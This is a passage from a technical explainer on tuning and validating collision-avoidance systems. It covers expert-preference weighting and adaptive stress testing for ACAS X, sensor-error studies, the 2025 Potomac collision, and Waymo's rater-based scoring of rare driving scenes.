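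utility = p₁ × score₁ + p₂ × score₂ + …, where score = exp(−(m ÷ t)²)

With this formula, a metric scores 1 at zero and 0.37 at its target. But the formula appears in the thesis without the minus sign, so scores rise as a metric gets worse. Either the sign is missing or the program minimised the total. Both versions favour lower values, but they penalise severe failures very differently. If a metric worsens from twice its target to three times, the score with the minus sign falls by less than 0.02, which would hardly affect the optimiser's choice of design. Without the sign, the score rises from 55 to 8,103, and avoiding that increase would outweigh almost everything else. The example below uses the version with the minus sign.

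The method then has four parts:

1. The designers state their initial guess for each weight as a probability distribution, called a prior. Lepird used an exponential distribution, which rules out negative weights, with the designers' guess as its mean.
2. An expert compares two designs and either picks one or declares no preference. Questions involving gambles, such as a certain outcome against a 50% chance of a better one, could reveal exact ratios between values, but people find them harder and answer less reliably.
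3. The computer calculates how probable the expert's answers would be under each possible set of weights. It multiplies this by the prior to get an updated distribution, following Bayes' rule.
4. It chooses the next pair of designs to show, and the process repeats.

The third part needs a model of expert error. Lepird assumes that an expert's weights vary a little from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution around their true values. An expert will then nearly always choose correctly between designs of very different utility, but may choose either one when their utilities are close. A contradictory answer makes the estimate less certain, but the calculation still works.

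Suppose an expert's weight on safety is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.7, and the rest goes to avoiding needless alerts. Design A scores 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for avoiding needless alerts, and design B scores 0.8 and 0.7. If each weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expert has a 3% chance of choosing B when the safety weight is 0.9 and a 74% chance when it is 0.7. Choosing B therefore raises the probability that the safety weight is 0.7 from 50% to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.03), or 96%.

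A second oddity is that the thesis's formula for these chances divides by the variance (0.001 in this example) instead of the standard deviation (0.03). This would raise the 74% to practically 100%, treating a hesitant expert as almost infallible. It may be only a notation error.

The computer chooses questions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Two equally likely weights have an entropy of one bit. Asking about A and B would reduce this to about 0.55 bits on average. If A were clearly better than B on both measures, everyone would choose A and the entropy would stay at one bit. The computer therefore calculates the entropy expected after an answer about each available pair, and asks about the pair with the lowest. According to the slides for a Stanford course, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, well-chosen comparisons could save 80% of the cost of collecting answers.

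Lepird first tried the method on simulated experts whose true weights he knew. For the same number of answers, choosing questions by entropy gave estimates closer to the true weights than the alternatives. One common shortcut, which always pairs the current favourite with its most promising rival, did worst when the experts made no mistakes. It revealed a lot about the top designs but little about the trade-offs elsewhere. When the simulated experts sometimes made mistakes, an older method based on linear programming did only slightly better than guessing. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization* (Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer, 2015) presented the method in a journal the same year.

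### A small test with a control

Lepird then tried the method on ACAS X with two penalties and two metrics, the rate of near mid-air collisions and the rate of advisories. He began with a weight of 0.990 on collisions and 0.010 on advisories. After the program had tried 50 designs, an expert compared some of them, choosing those that balanced safety with a tolerable number of alerts. From these choices, the method inferred weights of 0.508 on collisions and 0.492 on advisories.

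The weights multiply scores that depend on targets, so they express the importance of meeting the collision target relative to the alert target. They don't imply that the expert thought a collision was about as bad as an alert. With stricter targets, the same choices would have produced different weights.

Lepird ran two searches from the same 50 designs, one with the old weights and one with the new, each covering 50 more designs. The search with the old weights concentrated on safety and produced designs with too many alerts, while the search with the new weights produced designs closer to what the expert wanted. Because both searches had the same starting point and length, the change in weights most likely explains the difference. However, the test was small, and the expert's own wishes were the standard of success.

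### Twelve metrics and five designs

The full application covered eight penalties and twelve metrics and took several months. Lepird set the first weights by intuition and ran the search for several weeks. He then showed five of the best designs to the Federal Aviation Administration, its European counterpart programme SESAR, possible manufacturers and pilot associations. These groups stated preferences between the designs and commented that metrics 1 and 2 were better than necessary, that metrics 3 and 4 should improve even if metrics 1 and 2 had to get worse, and that metric 12 needed improvement.

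Lepird fed only the preferences into the program and continued the search with the new weights.

| Metric | Weight before | Weight after | Change in average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0750 | 0.0540 | almost none |
| 2 | 0.2250 | 0.0932 | almost none |
| 3 | 0.1225 | 0.1472 | −6% |
| 4 | 0.0350 | 0.0589 | −8% |
| 5 | 0.1050 | 0.0771 | +15% |
| 6 | 0.0175 | 0.1190 | +3% |
| 7 | 0.0350 | 0.0385 | +33% |
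| 8 | 0.0350 | 0.0448 | −31% |
| 9 | 0.1700 | 0.0371 | +9% |
| 10 | 0.0300 | 0.0470 | −3% |
| 11 | 0.1000 | 0.0500 | −90% |
| 12 | 0.0500 | 0.2320 | −3% |

The new weights matched the comments. Metrics 1 and 2 lost weight relative to 3 and 4, and the weight on metric 12 rose more than fourfold. Lepird counts the falls in metrics 3, 4 and 12 as improvements. He doesn't name the metrics, but he applies the same formula to all twelve, so a lower value should be better for each. If so, metrics 5, 6, 7 and 9 got worse.

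The worse results for metrics 5 and 9 make sense because their weights had been reduced. Metric 6 is harder to explain, because its weight rose nearly sevenfold although none of the comments Lepird lists mention it, and its average value still got slightly worse. The 90% fall in metric 11, whose weight had halved, is so much larger than the other changes that it could be a misprint.

Five designs form only ten pairs, which is very little evidence for twelve weights. Comparing five designs can give information about at most four independent combinations of the weights, however many people answer. The rest of the estimate depends on the prior, and therefore on the designers' first guesses. The sevenfold rise in the weight for metric 6 may reflect what the experts wanted, or the estimated weights may just be one of many sets that fit their answers.

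Lepird warns against reading too much into the before-and-after figures. The second search began where the first had ended, so he would have expected improvement even with the old weights. A fair test would also have continued the search with the old weights, as he had done in the small test, but he didn't have the computing time or staff. The programme's sponsors liked the new designs, and he reports similar success in several later rounds. This is good evidence that the method produced designs its users would accept, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the experts' choices.

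### Whose preferences the weights represent

Lepird asked each organisation to judge the designs according to its own stake in the project, then put all the answers into one model, which has a single set of true weights and treats departures from them as errors. If pilots consistently prefer quieter designs and a regulator consistently prefers more cautious ones, the program will treat them as one inconsistent expert and produce weights in between.

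The result also depends on how many answers each group gives. Suppose six people from manufacturers choose design A and three from pilot associations choose design B. Counting every person equally favours A, while counting each group equally produces a tie. If the project had agreed that pilots could reject any design they would not trust, A would be rejected. Someone has to choose between these rules, and pooling all the answers amounts to choosing to count every person equally.

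A project could instead estimate a separate set of weights for each group and search for designs that score well under all of them. If no such design existed, the groups would at least know what they disagreed about. Lepird left out the names of the metrics to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial", so outsiders can't tell what the groups gave up to improve metrics 3, 4 and 12.

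### When no setting of the numbers will work

Lepird did not use weights for one part of ACAS X, the "traffic, traffic" announcement that can warn the crew of a nearby aircraft before the system issues an advisory. Too many of these warnings distract the crew, but an advisory that comes less than six seconds after the warning, or with no warning, surprises them.

Lepird had the simulated pilots ignore the warnings, so changing the warning settings didn't change the flight paths. He could then store each simulation once and replay it with new settings, which cut the time per encounter from a quarter of a second to about 17 millionths of a second. At that speed, a genetic algorithm could map the whole Pareto front, the set of designs that can't improve on one measure without getting worse on another.

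ACAS X was worse than TCAS at every point on this front, so no choice of weights could have solved the problem. If it had issued as many traffic warnings as TCAS, it would have given about three times as many surprise advisories. A plot of its behaviour then showed that when two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude, ACAS X delayed warnings by as much as advisories. Warnings don't need this delay, because they don't tell the crew which way to go.

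The cause was a rule that required two conditions before a warning. Lepird changed the rule so that either condition was enough, and mapped the front again. Aviation administration experts then chose their preferred point on it. In 100,000 encounters, this design gave 1,056 warnings and TCAS gave 1,224, with 13 surprise advisories each. The experts still had to check individual encounters, because pilots might want some of the warnings that the optimiser had removed.

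When simulations are fast and there are only two or three metrics to compare, letting people choose directly from the front is better than inferring weights. With twelve metrics, covering the front takes far too many designs.

### Later methods

Lepird's full application used the average of the updated distribution as its weights and discarded the remaining uncertainty, which would have been large with ten pairs and twelve weights. In *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning*, Astudillo and Frazier (2019) criticise earlier work for treating such estimates as error-free, since mistakes in them can lead to a poor design.

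*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) uses two learned models, one that predicts a design's results and one that predicts how much the expert will like those results. The program alternates between asking the expert questions and running simulations, so new answers can redirect the search.

*User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a method that uses the expert's preferences while also steering the search towards the Pareto front. This addresses the fault in Smith's third row, where the program settled on a design that was worse than another on both measures. The method came closer to the front than competing methods on three artificial problems and three engineering ones, including vehicle safety and side impacts on cars. It also had lower utility regret, the gap between the best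 possible utility and the utility of the design it found. Researchers can measure that gap only if they know the true preferences, so the answers probably came from a program rather than from engineers with conflicting interests.

In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) extend the approach to problems where a solution combines separate choices and where goals such as price, quality and sustainability conflict. They too find that weights are hard to set in advance and that having people compare candidate solutions is promising.

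Experts' choices can also correct the simulator. *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses experts' preferences to build a model of how air taxis will move through city airspace, because there was little data on such flights. This is useful for new kinds of aircraft, because even perfect weights will produce a bad design if the simulated traffic is unrealistic.

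## Searching automatically for failures in aircraft collision warnings

Smith's tuned design for parallel runways alerted too late in some extreme encounters, and random simulation finds such encounters only by chance. Engineers testing ACAS X therefore also used a program that steers simulated encounters toward a near mid-air collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of it.

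### How the program looks for a collision

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest total reward. In the ACAS X tests, the program could change only how the simulated pilots turned, climbed, descended and changed speed when they were not following an advisory. A statistical model of US radar data supplied the probability of each manoeuvre. The program could not change ACAS X itself, which the Federal Aviation Administration supplied as compiled software with its internal state hidden.

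The program controls these manoeuvres through random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulator's random draws. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the program can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. It does not need to read the internal state of ACAS X.

Each run starts from the same positions and lasts up to 50 simulated seconds. At each second, the program either tries a new seed or repeats one it has tried before. When it repeats one, it picks the seed with the highest value of

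average reward + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of times the program has reached this point, n is the number of times it has tried the seed, and c sets how much the program explores. Lee and colleagues set c at 100. Suppose one seed has averaged −300 over 50 tries and another has averaged −340 over 5. The first gets −300 + 28 = −272 and the second gets −340 + 90 = −250, so the program tries the second again even though its average is worse.

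When a run reaches a new point, the program picks the remaining seeds at random, then updates the averages along the path. After 1,000 to 3,000 runs, depending on the test, it returns the best path it has seen. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, would find the best possible path if it ran forever, but in practice "the most likely failure" means the most likely one the program found.

### Why the reward favours likely failures

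Almost any collision warning fails if the surroundings are hostile enough, because a simulated pilot can always dive at the other aircraft at the last moment. Failures that could plausibly happen are more useful to engineers. The reward therefore has three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a near mid-air collision
- a penalty equal to the miss distance, the closest the aircraft came, if it doesn't
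- the logarithm of the probability of the manoeuvres at each earlier second

The rewards use logarithms because reinforcement learning adds rewards up, while the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the path with the highest sum is also the most probable.

Suppose one path has steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, and another has three steps of 0.2. The first path has a probability of 0.0025 and the second 0.008. The logarithms of the steps' probabilities add up to −5.99 and −4.83, so the program correctly ranks the second path higher. If it added the raw probabilities, it would get 1.01 and 0.6 and rank the first higher, because the two ordinary steps would offset the very improbable one.

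The miss distance guides the search before the program has found any failure. A run in which the aircraft pass 600 feet apart scores better than one in which they pass 2,000 feet apart, so the program explores more runs like it. Once the program has found a near mid-air collision, a smaller miss distance no longer raises the score, so it can improve only by finding a more probable way for one to happen.

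Speeds and turn rates vary continuously, so Lee and colleagues had to use probability densities instead of probabilities. They report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one encounter. These densities give a rough ranking of encounters by likelihood, but not the chance that one will happen.

### What the first searches found

Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions from 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found such collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. They also ran random simulations using the same computing time as the two-aircraft search and found none.

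People then sorted the failures into types. In some, two aircraft were passing safely at different altitudes until one suddenly accelerated towards the other. Lee and colleagues think such cases are even rarer than their model implies, because the simulated pilots ignored the "traffic, traffic" announcement, which would usually have warned a real crew by then.

The most instructive failure involved three aircraft. Aircraft that carry the system exchange messages in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. If a third aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it normally stays level while they fly around it. The search found encounters in which all three received conflicting messages. None moved out of the way, and in one example they had a near mid-air collision after 38 seconds.

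Lee and colleagues took this fault to the ACAS X developers and learned that it was already known and that the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it. The search had still found a real design fault without any hint of where to look.

### Failures that only ACAS X has

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS needs to know whether ACAS X fails anywhere that TCAS succeeds. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, searched for such cases in 2018. They ran two simulators side by side, identical except that one contained ACAS X and the other TCAS, and fed both the same seeds. The reward is

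reward = ACAS X result − TCAS result + sum of (log p₁ + log p₂)

Each result is the fixed bonus if there was a near mid-air collision, and otherwise the negative of the miss distance. p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of each step in the two simulators. If both systems fail, the bonuses cancel out. The program scores highest when the aircraft with ACAS X nearly collide and those with TCAS stay far apart.

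Even after ACAS X has failed, the formula as written lets the program raise its score by increasing the miss distance in the TCAS run. If distances are in feet, ten extra feet raise the score as much as making the path about 22,000 times more probable. The program may therefore return a more dramatic failure instead of the most probable one.

Lee and colleagues drew 2,700 starting encounters from the radar model. Each search took three hours on one processor, or 8,100 processor-hours in all. They kept the ten best paths from each starting encounter, 27,000 in total. Of these, 28 contained near mid-air collisions, and all 28 came from ten of the starting encounters.

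They then swapped the two systems to look for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. This search found 39 near mid-air collisions from 22 starts. The difference between the two searches agrees with earlier evidence that ACAS X is safer, but the counts do not measure how much safer. The program forces failures to happen, so its success rate is weak evidence of how often they occur in real traffic. Paths from the same start may also be variations on one failure, so it is fairer to compare the number of starts, ten in the first search and 22 in the second, than the number of collisions.

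For estimates of actual risk, Lee and colleagues cite official simulations in which the same version of ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS, depending on the set of encounters.

### An encounter in which the advisory caused the danger

In one of the failures, two aircraft are at around 35,000 feet. The upper one is descending and the lower one is climbing, each at more than 70 feet per second. One is turning away, but after eight seconds it turns back towards the other. A sudden turn like this makes it hard for a collision warning system to estimate when the aircraft will meet.

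Shortly afterwards, ACAS X tells both crews to level off. The simulated pilots take five seconds to respond, during which each aircraft climbs or descends about 350 feet. Levelling off with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity then takes nearly nine more seconds and another 300 feet. The aircraft pass through each other's altitude before they can level off.

ACAS X then strengthens its advisories in the same direction as before. The aircraft that began above is now below, and ACAS X instructs its crew to climb and the other crew to descend. Both crews obey, and the aircraft have a near mid-air collision at 40 seconds. In the TCAS run there is no advisory, and the aircraft cross without a near mid-air collision.

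Lee and colleagues link this failure to ACAS X's late alerts, which make the system less of a nuisance but leave pilots too little time to respond at high vertical speeds. In two other ACAS X failures they describe, TCAS resolved the conflict because it alerted both crews earlier. To decide whether ACAS X should alert earlier, designers would have to weigh these encounters against all the ordinary ones in which crews would hear more alerts.

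### What the experts changed and judged

Before the differential search, Lee and colleagues added a strong penalty for any encounter in which a pilot accelerates hard against an advisory. The first searches had found several near mid-air collisions in which a simulated pilot did this during the delay before responding. The ACAS X team already knew about these and wanted the program to look for other kinds. The penalty was similar to the team's ban on second reversals. It also means the program will tend to miss any new fault that appears only when a pilot manoeuvres against an advisory.

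After the search, the experts also examined the failures and judged all of them to be operationally rare, meaning that aircraft seldom fly that way. One involved an aircraft turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. In another, the aircraft began in such an odd arrangement that nobody could say how they had got there.

The program could not detect this last problem, because its reward includes only the probability of what happens after the start. The model's densities for the three published failures range from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴, yet the experts considered all three rare. Their judgement was necessary, but it is also a weak point in the evidence, because Lee and colleagues give no cut-off for rarity and some of the people involved in the assessment worked on validating ACAS X.

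### Small drones and a faster search

The Federal Aviation Administration is also developing ACAS sXu, a version for small drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. In 2022, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*. Small drones can pass much closer to each other than airliners can, so a near collision here means coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically.

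Lipkis and colleagues replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbances to choose, and found many more failures for a given amount of effort. One likely reason is that seeds are arbitrary numbers, so discovering that one seed produces a dangerous turn gives tree search no information about a seed that produces a slightly sharper turn. A neural network can apply what it learns to similar situations.

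The study also gives a reason not to rely on experts to direct the search. Random testing often needs people to set up situations in which they expect trouble, but independent testers are supposed to find problems that nobody expected. In this study, people grouped the failures into categories after the search had found them. An expert's penalty saves computing time when the known failures are well understood, but it makes sense to run at least some searches without one to look for unexpected failures.

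### What a search cannot find

If a search returns no near mid-air collision, there may be none to find, or the program may have missed one. Lee and colleagues could not tell which explanation applied to the 82 two-aircraft starts where their first search found nothing. The same is true of 2,690 of the 2,700 starts in the differential study, and of every starting position they didn't sample.

A search also finds only what its designers have defined as a failure. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve simulated ACAS Xu, the version for larger remotely piloted aircraft, with two aircraft flying at the same speed and converging at 45 degrees. One followed the system's guidance, which repeatedly turned it left and right without getting it past the other. The aircraft stayed 1.4 kilometres apart, so a program looking for near mid-air collisions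 would have counted this as a success.

The search also misses any failure that the simulator does not model. In the ACAS X searches, the simulated sensors made no errors and the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the program could not find collisions caused by a misread altitude or a slow pilot, however long it ran.

### Why small errors can matter so much

Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), studied what happens when the simulation includes such errors. The warning system uses the altimeter throughout an encounter, so an altimeter error can change the advisory as well as the measured vertical distance between the aircraft. The conventional method leaves out the effect on the advisory because it runs each encounter once with perfect sensors and then adds a random altimeter error to the final vertical distance.

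In one example with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, both aircraft are descending and only one pilot responds. With perfect sensors, the system tells the pilot to continue descending, then to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart vertically. Adding an altimeter error with a standard deviation of 76 feet to this distance would practically never produce a near mid-air collision. But when Stroeve put sensor errors into the simulation itself, the system sometimes told the pilot to descend faster instead of climbing, and the aircraft nearly collided. In encounters like this, the final distances tended to be either under 200 feet or well over 1,000.

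*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) found that the conventional method therefore often underestimates the probability of a near mid-air collision. The table shows how much the estimates rose when the simulation included altimeter errors.

| Type of encounter | Increase for TCAS | Increase for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
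| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Turns and changes in vertical speed | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that engineers may have tuned ACAS Xa with the conventional method and so made it less robust to the errors which that method leaves out. This is plausible, because optimising in a simulator does not select for robustness to errors the simulator never produces. But the percentages are relative to each system's own risk, and ACAS Xa started from a lower risk than TCAS in turning encounters, so the same absolute increase gives a larger percentage. Stroeve also constructed the encounters so that the aircraft would come dangerously close, and did not weight them by how often they happen in real traffic.

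Stroeve found that pilots failing to respond affects the risk much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. A slow response can be worse than none. In one encounter, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded normally and 450 feet apart when one ignored the advisory. When that pilot responded late, ACAS Xa had already issued a climb advisory to the other aircraft, and the two had a near mid-air collision.

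A search program could control sensor errors and pilot delays as well as manoeuvres, which Lee and colleagues mention as future work. They would first need realistic probabilities for these errors and delays, or the program would exploit any error to which the model assigned too high a probability.

### Proofs about a simpler model

Formal verification can show that a failure is impossible, which no search can do. Engineers describe the system mathematically, and a computer either checks every possible state or proves a statement that covers them all.

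Suppose an aircraft in level flight will meet another in 20 seconds, and its crew receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot responds within five seconds and accelerates upward at a quarter of the force of gravity or more, the aircraft will gain at least 336 feet by the time they meet. It will then pass at least 100 feet above the other aircraft, provided that aircraft stays level and is no more than 236 feet above the first one's starting altitude. This calculation covers infinitely many flight paths, including every quicker response and stronger climb. It no longer holds if the pilot waits ten seconds or the other aircraft starts to climb.

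Researchers have applied probabilistic model checking and theorem proving to ACAS X. Probabilistic model checking divides an encounter into a finite number of states and calculates the probability of a collision across all of them. Theorem proving treats motion as continuous and proves which advisories keep the aircraft apart. Comparing those advisories with the ones ACAS X gives can reveal states where its advice may not prevent a near mid-air collision.

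Both methods struggle with large systems, so these studies covered only core parts of ACAS X and used simpler models of aircraft and pilots than the simulators did. If a theorem prover fails to find a proof, the property may still be true. Proofs work best for basic properties of the advisory logic, while searches are better suited to testing how the complete software behaves in complicated encounters. Neither approach accounts for anything missing from its model. The Federal Aviation Administration used differential search alongside other tools when it validated ACAS X.

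### ACAS X in 2026

RTCA, the US body that writes technical standards for aircraft equipment, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Lee and colleagues expected airlines to adopt it widely in the near future. More than seven years later, no aircraft was using ACAS Xa in service, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

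Regulation explains part of the delay. European rules did not recognise ACAS Xa until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment they couldn't certify for European airspace. No rule requires airlines to switch. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers can keep producing the existing ones indefinitely.

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan airport collided with an army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. It issued no instruction to climb or descend, because TCAS withholds such advisories below 900 feet during a descent. Designers set this limit to prevent needless alerts, including those for aircraft waiting on the ground. Newer transponders can report that an aircraft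 is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit.

ACAS Xa has the same limit. MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident for the investigators and found that ACAS Xa would have announced the traffic eight seconds earlier but still given no advisory. A differential search is unlikely to expose a limit like this, because both systems have it and would fail in the same case.

The laboratory then lowered the limit to 300 feet. This reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 65% with TCAS and by more than 90% with ACAS Xa, compared with unmodified TCAS. Equipping the helicopter with a draft version of ACAS Xr, the variant for helicopters, and leaving the jet unchanged reduced the risk by more than 50%.

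These simulations included sensor errors but assumed that pilots always obeyed an advisory after five seconds, so Stroeve's results suggest some caution about the exact figures. The simulations also cover one accident and do not show how many needless alerts a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches.

The NTSB recommended moving both new and existing aircraft to ACAS X, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) by the airline pilots' union, ALPA. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), Wagner, who led the investigators' work on the jet's systems, also proposed two recommendations about the altitude limit. Commenting on a bill in Congress, the NTSB objected that it would only require the Federal Aviation Administration to evaluate whether lowering the limit was feasible.

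## Driverless cars: rare road events, human raters and school buses

Aircraft rarely come close to colliding, so the ACAS X engineers had to generate most of their dangerous encounters from models. Driverless taxi companies, by contrast, record so much driving that they can search the recordings for rare events. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that October, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States.

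### Finding rare events in the recordings

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of rare scenes. Researchers use it to test end-to-end driving systems, which turn camera images directly into a path for the car. Waymo's software had already labelled the vehicles, people and road layout in each recording, so the team could write rules that picked out unusual scenes, such as a cyclist losing control or a flooded road. They also used Google's Gemini model to search for particular rare objects.

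In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, which left roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. The finished dataset has 4,021 scenes, about half of them for training and the rest for validation and testing. Xu and colleagues report a total length of 12 hours, although 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each would last 22 hours.

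The reviewers saw only the driving that the search had selected. If one mile in a thousand of the rejected driving was also rare, the search missed about 6,400 miles, three times as many as the reviewers kept. The true share of rare driving could therefore be higher than the 0.03% the team found.

Engineers can also replay a recorded event in simulation with the current software driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes one event in which a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign. Waymo's simulated car predicted that the truck would enter its lane and braked fully, slowing from 44 to 31 mph. Engineers can vary such an event, for example by making the truck arrive half a second later, and train the software on the versions it handles badly.

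Replay is harder for an end-to-end system because once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, the simulator has to generate the images its cameras would have captured. Xu and colleagues thought doing this realistically would take too many resources, so they asked people to judge possible paths instead.

### How raters score a path

Raters watch the whole scene and pick the critical moment, when the danger first becomes visible and the car starts to respond. A program generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds and narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three paths, and at least one must show good driving.

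Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more if a path has several faults. A path needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.

These deductions work like the penalties in the ACAS X cost function, and their relative sizes are also debatable. Under the basic rule, a path with one safety fault scores 8 points, the same as a safe path with needless braking and an unnecessary lane change.

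The Rater Feedback Score measures how well a driving model's proposed path matches the three rated ones. It allows some tolerance around each rated path at two moments. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the tolerance is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five seconds. These distances shrink at lower speeds, to half at walking pace. For each rated path and each moment,

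score = rater's score × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

The program finds d by dividing the errors along and across the road by their respective tolerances and taking the larger result. A path within both tolerances gets the rater's full score, and one with a d of 2 gets a tenth of it. The program takes the best of the three scores at each moment, averages the scores for the two moments and raises any average below 4 to 4.

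### Why distance from the recorded path can mislead

Researchers have usually scored a driving model by the average distance between its proposed path and the path in the recording. This treats the recorded path as the only right answer, although a driver often has several good options.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A car is travelling at 12 metres per second when a mattress appears in its lane, 30 metres ahead. The next lane to the left is empty, and the recorded driver moved into it. Raters scored three paths:

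| Rated path | Position after 3 seconds | Position after 5 seconds | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes, as recorded | 36 m ahead, 3.5 m left | 60 m ahead, 3.5 m left | 10 |
| Brake to a stop | 22.5 m ahead | 24 m ahead | 8 |
| Drive straight on | 36 m ahead | 60 m ahead | 4 |

Braking lost one point for being unnecessary and one for being inefficient. Driving straight on lost two points for safety, two for reaction time and two at the raters' discretion.

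Three driving models then propose paths for the same scene:

| Proposed path | Average distance from the recorded path | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes and stops 25 m ahead | 24 m | 8 |
| Keeps its speed and moves 0.5 m left | 3 m | 4 |
| Keeps its speed and moves 2 m left | 1.5 m | 6.6 |

The first model stops safely and the second hits the mattress, yet the distance metric ranks the second model higher. The Rater Feedback Score correctly ranks the first model higher.

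The third model's path is 1.5 metres to the right of the best path. After three seconds, this error is 1.5 times the tolerance, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2. After five seconds, the same error is within the tolerance and scores 10. The average is 6.6, which is too high if the car has already clipped the mattress.

### How good the rater score is

Real models also ranked differently on the two measures. Among the 19 models that researchers submitted, WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rater score than most. HMVLM had a larger distance error than many but one of the best rater scores.

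The rater score can also serve as a training reward. A model called Poutine was trained this way and scored 7.99, while AutoVLA was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path and scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from training with a reward to its choice of reward. But the two models also learned from different data, and a model trained on a score should do well on that score.

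Xu and colleagues checked the measure by making three changes that they expected to improve a model. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 when they trained it on the rare scenes, to 7.30 with more cameras, and to 7.39 when it could generate several answers. These increases matched their expectations, but they had no separate evidence, such as crash rates, that each change made the driving safer.

The minimum score of 4 is a bigger concern for safety. A model that swerved into oncoming traffic would score 4, the same as one that hit the mattress. If a model's score fell from 8 to 4 in one scene out of a hundred, its average would drop by only 0.04, much less than Poutine's 0.21 lead over UniPlan, another strong model. The score is useful for comparing typical performance in difficult scenes, but someone still has to look individually at the scenes where a model did worst.

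### A model of an attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo judges its software's ability to avoid collisions by comparing it with a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON is a statistical model of how quickly people respond to danger when they are already watching the road, and it does not use opinions about individual scenes.

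The model's response time increases with the ramp-up time, which is how long a situation takes to develop from normal driving into a clear conflict:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

If, for illustration, the intercept is 0.3 seconds and the slope is 0.6, a danger that develops in half a second gets a response after 0.6 seconds, and one that develops over two seconds gets a response after 1.5 seconds. Engineers run Waymo's software and NIEON through the same scenarios and compare how often each collides and how often the collisions cause injury.

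NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver, because real drivers are sometimes drunk or looking at their phones. But Waymo chooses the intercept based on the risk it considers acceptable, so the company being tested sets its own pass mark. The test covers only how a car responds after someone else creates a danger.

The limits of such a comparison became clear on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road from behind a stopped vehicle, and her injuries were minor. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo's description of this model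 fits NIEON.

A small difference in response time can produce that result. If both drivers brake at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, a human who starts braking about 0.27 seconds later will hit the child at 14 mph instead of 6 mph.

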